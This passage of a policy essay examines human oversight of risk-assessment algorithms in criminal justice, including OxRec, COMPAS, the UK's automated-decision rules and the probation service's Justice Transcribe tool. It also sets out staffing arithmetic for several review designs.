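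Whichever definition of AI is adopted, it has little to do with how much officials rely on a tool. The inspectors decided that three tools for assessing male sex offenders are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues are unconvinced, because those tools are also based on statistical research. Officers' final judgements matched those tools in 82 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for OxRec. On the inspectors' reading, the oversight duty therefore covers OxRec, which officers depart from more often, but not the other three. The Act would not cover a questionnaire that officers score on paper, because an AI system has to run on a machine.

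### Warnings in Wisconsin, meaningful involvement in Britain

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they use their own discretion and the score does not determine the sentence. It also required the scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

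Green finds it contradictory to let judges consider a score but not let it decide the sentence. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, he argues, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. He is right about the reasoning in Loomis's own case, but the general rule is more defensible than he allows, because a score can influence a sentence without settling it. The bigger problem is that the rule is hard to enforce, since a judge can comply by reading the warnings and stating that the score was not decisive, and an appeal court has no good way to check whether that is true.

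Britain has made its rules on automated decisions more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a framework that relies on safeguards, such as the right to challenge a decision and have a person intervene. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Under the ICO's draft guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*, reviewers should be trained to understand a system's logic, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement.

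The police have separate but similar rules. According to the British government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, they can set the safeguards aside for limited reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an inquiry, if they reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable" with meaningful human involvement. A long backlog could delay that reconsideration.

Training and authority are of limited use to officers who have little time to exercise them. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) report in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice* that probation officers in England and Wales usually prepare reports for magistrates' courts on the same day, and that every such report includes risk scores. An officer entitled to question those scores may still have only a few hours to interview the offender and write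 the report.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

Green thinks better definitions of oversight would not solve the problem. After examining 41 laws, guidelines and other policies, he argues that they require oversight people cannot reliably provide, and that they make bad tools look safe because a person appears to be in control.

For the first flaw, Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. In other experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. Green also argues that agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction.

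OxRec is a good example of the second flaw Green describes. In the inspectors' analysis, the officer's judgement keeps the tool from being illegal, yet the service's own training podcast compared that judgement to tossing a coin. Green adds that oversight rules shift the blame to junior staff. After facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he said himself that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

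Green gives too little weight to evidence that people can correct errors. He mentions the Allegheny County hotline workers in half a sentence and contrasts them with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. But those workers caught errors in real cases, and some American judges have also improved on an algorithm by overruling it. It would be more accurate to say that oversight often fails but is more likely to work when reviewers have information the tool lacks.

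His evidence also combines two opposite failures. The London police trusted a machine too much, while the American judges he cites overruled risk scores too often, usually to jail people. Only the police's error is substitution. The Dane County trial suggests that the power to override can protect a person's judgement without making decisions more accurate.

Green proposes instead that agencies justify a tool before they use it, with evidence that human oversight of it works, and obtain public approval. An agency that doesn't trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. The demand for evidence is sensible, and nobody had met it for the Dutch software. But in an understaffed agency, abandoning a mediocre tool helps only if overworked staff do better without it, and Green accepts that algorithms often predict better than people.

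### Do any of the rules require enough time?

None of these laws or rulings sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. The AI Act comes closest by requiring that overseers have the "necessary support", which a court could interpret to include time. The Act also generally requires two people to separately confirm a match made by systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, though countries can exempt the police. It has no such rule for risk scores. The ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement are not exhaustive, so the regulator could also consider time.

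The rules could still indirectly force an agency to hire people. In the invented police unit, the only officer spends 400 of her 420 minutes scoring 40 reports. If a court ruled that scoring alone is not meaningful involvement, she would have to extend all 40 assessments, at 35 minutes each. The extra 1,400 minutes would require more than three additional officers.

A government that did not want to pay for human oversight could pass a law authorising automated decisions and offer a review to anyone who asks. This would be much cheaper, but a woman wrongly given a low score would have to know about the score, realise it was wrong and ask for a review while she was in danger. Even two requests would take the officer 70 minutes, when only 20 are available.

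## Can technology relieve a staff shortage and leave the judgement to people?

A risk-assessment tool saves time by replacing part of an officer's judgement. An agency could instead use software for the paperwork around a decision and leave officers more time to think. The Probation Service in England and Wales is trying this on a large scale. It had 5,636 probation officers in March 2025, 1,479 short of its target, according to the National Audit Office's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak probation service performance*. In early 2026 it gave all its officers Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes their meetings with people on probation and drafts a summary for the case file.

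### How many hours does Justice Transcribe save?

The justice ministry piloted transcription tools in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales in 2025, as Richards (2025) told parliament in *Probation*. The national rollout followed in February and March 2026. In October 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British government spending, published a case study presenting the programme as an example for other public bodies. The NAO's press release, *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*, repeats the ministry's estimate that the tool will save around 450,000 hours a year.

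That estimate is a forecast. The Ministry of Justice modelled how many staff would use the tool, how many meetings they would hold and how much time the tool would save per meeting. Its statistics on actual use, *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), count meetings and convert them into hours by assuming that the tool saves ten minutes each time.

| Data up to | Meetings summarised since October 2025 | Hours saved at ten minutes each |
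|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 133,000 |
| 29 July 2026 | 1.2 million | 200,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1.5 million | 250,000 |

Between June and mid-September, staff used the tool for about 700,000 meetings in 104 days, a rate of about 2.5 million a year. A saving of ten minutes per meeting would free about 410,000 hours a year, so the number of meetings is close to what the forecast requires. The ten-minute figure is doubtful, and the ministry itself calls it a "broad operational assumption". If the tool saves only five minutes per meeting, the total falls by half.

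The reported results do not show whether the tool saves time overall. The Ministry of Justice reported a 75 percent reduction in note-taking time as an early result of the pilot. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, cites a reported reduction of 50 percent. A reduction in note-taking time is not necessarily a net saving, because officers have to check the draft. Users rate the tool 4.7 out of 5, but the rating comes from voluntary reviews in the app and doesn't measure time. To measure the saving, researchers would have to compare how officers spent their working days in areas with and without the tool. The pilot made this comparison possible.

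Even if the forecast is right, 450,000 hours is the work of about 270 full-time staff, less than a fifth of the officer shortfall in March 2025. The ministry says there are over 12,000 users, so each would gain about 45 minutes a week.

### Where the time goes

Probation staff told the NAO that they engage better with the people they supervise now that they spend less time on notes. This is plausible, since an officer who isn't typing can look at the person across the table. But McClory-Tiarks and colleagues suggest that taking notes by hand may itself be part of building a relationship, and that checking the software's output could add to an officer's work.

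The ministry's statistics do not track what officers do with the minutes they save. *Transcribing trust*, published by the Global Government Forum, asks whether staff will gain time for people and reflection or will have to take on more cases. The pressure to do the latter is strong because the Sentencing Act 2026 increases the use of community sentences. The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) reports that Justice Transcribe is speeding up probation decisions in a scheme to release some 4,500 prisoners early. The newspaper attributes this claim to the NAO, whose press release does not mention early release. If the newspaper is right, the service is using some of the saved time to process more people.

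Technology that saves one person time can also create work for another. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial in which police in Hertfordshire used AI to write witness statements. The officers had less to write, but the disclosure officer and the prosecutors had more work because they had to disclose every version the software produced. Counting only the officers' hours would have made the trial look like a success.

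### Can a transcription error change a risk judgement?

Probation officers use notes of earlier meetings to judge risk, so an error in the notes can affect that judgement. Suppose a man tells his officer that he has stopped walking past his former partner's house. A summary that drops the word "stopped" makes him look dangerous, and one that drops the whole remark removes a reason to ask more questions. The officer who was in the room can catch either mistake that afternoon, but a colleague who takes over the case a month later probably can't.

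Errors could also reach a judge. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, the ministry is piloting the technology in courts, where it drafts notes from probation staff's interviews for pre-sentence reports. Staff are supposed to review the notes, which are one of several sources for the report. But they usually write reports for magistrates' courts on the same day, so the review may be hasty. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues think high workloads could make staff more likely to rely too heavily on AI in general.

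The ministry's statistics give no error rate for Justice Transcribe, and the *Explorer* listed the tool's transparency record as still in progress. A study of social workers by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that AI transcription tools saved time but introduced risks such as invented content, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. In the health service, the patient body Healthwatch England found AI programs getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Probation staff use a different tool, Justice Transcribe, so these findings are a reason to test it but don't show that it fails.

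Handwritten notes contain mistakes too, and a tired officer writing up six meetings from memory may do worse than the software. Researchers could compare both kinds of note with recordings of the same meetings. This would be much easier than testing a risk score, because what someone said is a matter of fact. Testing whether a summary has picked out what matters is harder, because deciding what matters is itself a judgement.

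### Leveson on administration and prediction

The overview to Brian Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* puts the Crown Court's backlog at nearly 80,000 cases in September 2025, with some trial dates as late as 2030. In the second part of the review, published in February 2026, Leveson, a retired senior judge, recommends AI for transcribing hearings, summarising schedules of evidence and scheduling trials. He also wants a pilot of AI interpretation and technology to help with pre-sentence reports. But he warns against tools that forecast outcomes, because he thinks they carry too much potential for bias, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*.

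This is a reasonable division, but some of his administrative tools come close to judgement. AI that supports charging decisions could influence whom the state prosecutes, and a summary of the evidence could influence what a defence lawyer asks to see. *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II* calls his vision of AI "borderline utopian". That seems too harsh on his wider argument, since he blames the backlog mainly on chronic underfunding and insists that efficiency measures will not be enough without more money and structural reform.

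His objection to prediction also does not address the efficiency paradox, because even an unbiased score could replace an officer's judgement. The government has received the opposite advice. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that the Independent Sentencing Review of May 2025 proposed using AI tools to assess whether a person is suitable for a community sentence.

Prisons and probation services already use prediction routinely. Since 2002, probation staff have used the Offender Assessment System, which includes a statistical score for reoffending. Since 2019, every prison has had a tool that estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. The ministry advertises it partly as a way to spare staff from searching through data. Agencies like these need ways to keep officers using their own judgement when they have a score in front of them. The studies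 of VioGén, OxRec and the Public Safety Assessment were not designed to test such methods, so their evidence is indirect.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

An officer can enter a risk level and a one-line reason, then see the software's score before making a final decision. The Dutch probation software showed the score first. If each entry takes two minutes, entries for all 43,500 annual uses of OxRec would take 1,450 hours, a little less than one person's working year.

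Even if the entries changed no decisions, the agency would learn from them how often officers' own assessments matched the score before they saw it, and how often seeing it changed their minds. Neither figure can be worked out from Spain's 95 percent acceptance rate.

It is less clear that the entries would protect officers' judgement. The pathology experts also made their own estimates first, and they still changed some right answers to wrong ones. They may have forgotten their estimates after two weeks, though, so an officer who wrote down a view a minute ago might defend it better. But a hurried officer might enter "medium" every time.

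### Reserving time for full reviews

An agency can set aside hours for full assessments and forbid managers to use that time for scoring. In the invented police unit with one officer left, reserving 105 minutes for three extended assessments would leave time to score only 31 of the 40 reports. Nine women would get no assessment, and the force would have to admit it. Some forces may prefer to score every report, which is defensible if the tool is good enough.

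Software for paperwork could provide the reserved time instead. A tenth of the ministry's 450,000 hours would be enough for 60,000 reviews of 45 minutes each, if the saving is real and managers don't fill the time with new cases.

The best evidence for this arrangement comes from a study in Allegheny County, but it did not vary how much time the hotline workers had. In *Raising the Stakes*, taking longer to decide did not protect participants from wrong advice, so setting time aside for officers to decide probably helps only if they use it to look for facts that the tool lacks.

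### Sending uncertain cases to people

A force that can fully review 150 of its 1,000 reports could have the software select the 150 with scores closest to the cutoff for review, and decide the rest by score alone. At 45 minutes each, the reviews would take about 113 hours. Because the number of reviews is fixed, a rise in reports would not overwhelm the reviewers, but they would see a smaller share of the cases.

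This method has a weakness, because a score can be far from the cutoff and still be wrong. The software might have treated María's case as clear, for example. The force could also have staff review the cases with missing answers, but there may be too many. More than 60 percent of the usable Basque questionnaires from 2008 had missing answers.

Rambachan's reanalysis of New York bail decisions gives some support to dividing the work between people and an algorithm. But he divided the cases by where judges make mistakes, and an agency can learn where its own staff make mistakes only by studying their past decisions. How close a score is to a cutoff is easier to calculate, but it may be a poor guide to where people can improve on the tool.

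This arrangement also accepts substitution openly in the other 850 cases. In the EU, a force might need a law that authorises those decisions.

### Auditing accepted scores

A supervisor can take a random sample of the scores that officers accepted and have a colleague reassess those cases without seeing the scores. Most of the sample should be low scores, because false negatives otherwise stay hidden until someone gets hurt. If a full assessment would contradict 5 percent of the accepted low scores, a random sample of 60 of them has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case. Reassessing 60 cases at 45 minutes each would take 45 hours. The audit would have to happen within days to help the women in the sample. A disagreement between two officers also would not prove that the score was wrong.

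Software faults need a different check, which is to recalculate some scores by hand from the published formula. Rereading case files did not expose OxRec's swapped formulas, but a programmer with a few test cases could probably have found the error in less than a day.

### Practising without the tool

Officers can keep their skills by handling some cases with the score hidden. If an officer does a full 45-minute assessment instead of a 10-minute scoring in one case out of 20, this adds 35 minutes per 20 cases, or less than two minutes per case. A colleague can calculate the score afterwards as a safeguard, which adds another 10 minutes per practice case.

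There is little evidence that practice prevents skills from fading in this kind of work. The experienced pathologists' lower reliance on AI is weak evidence, since they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The child-protection teams that saw a score only in the morning show that an agency can work both with and without one, but the researchers did not test whether the afternoon sessions preserved anyone's skills.

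If the agency chooses the practice cases at random, it also gets a comparison like the one in Dane County. The Dutch probation service began a much longer period of practice when it switched off OxRec. Before it asks officers to use the tool again, it could compare their estimates from the pause with later reconvictions to see how well they judge risk on their own.
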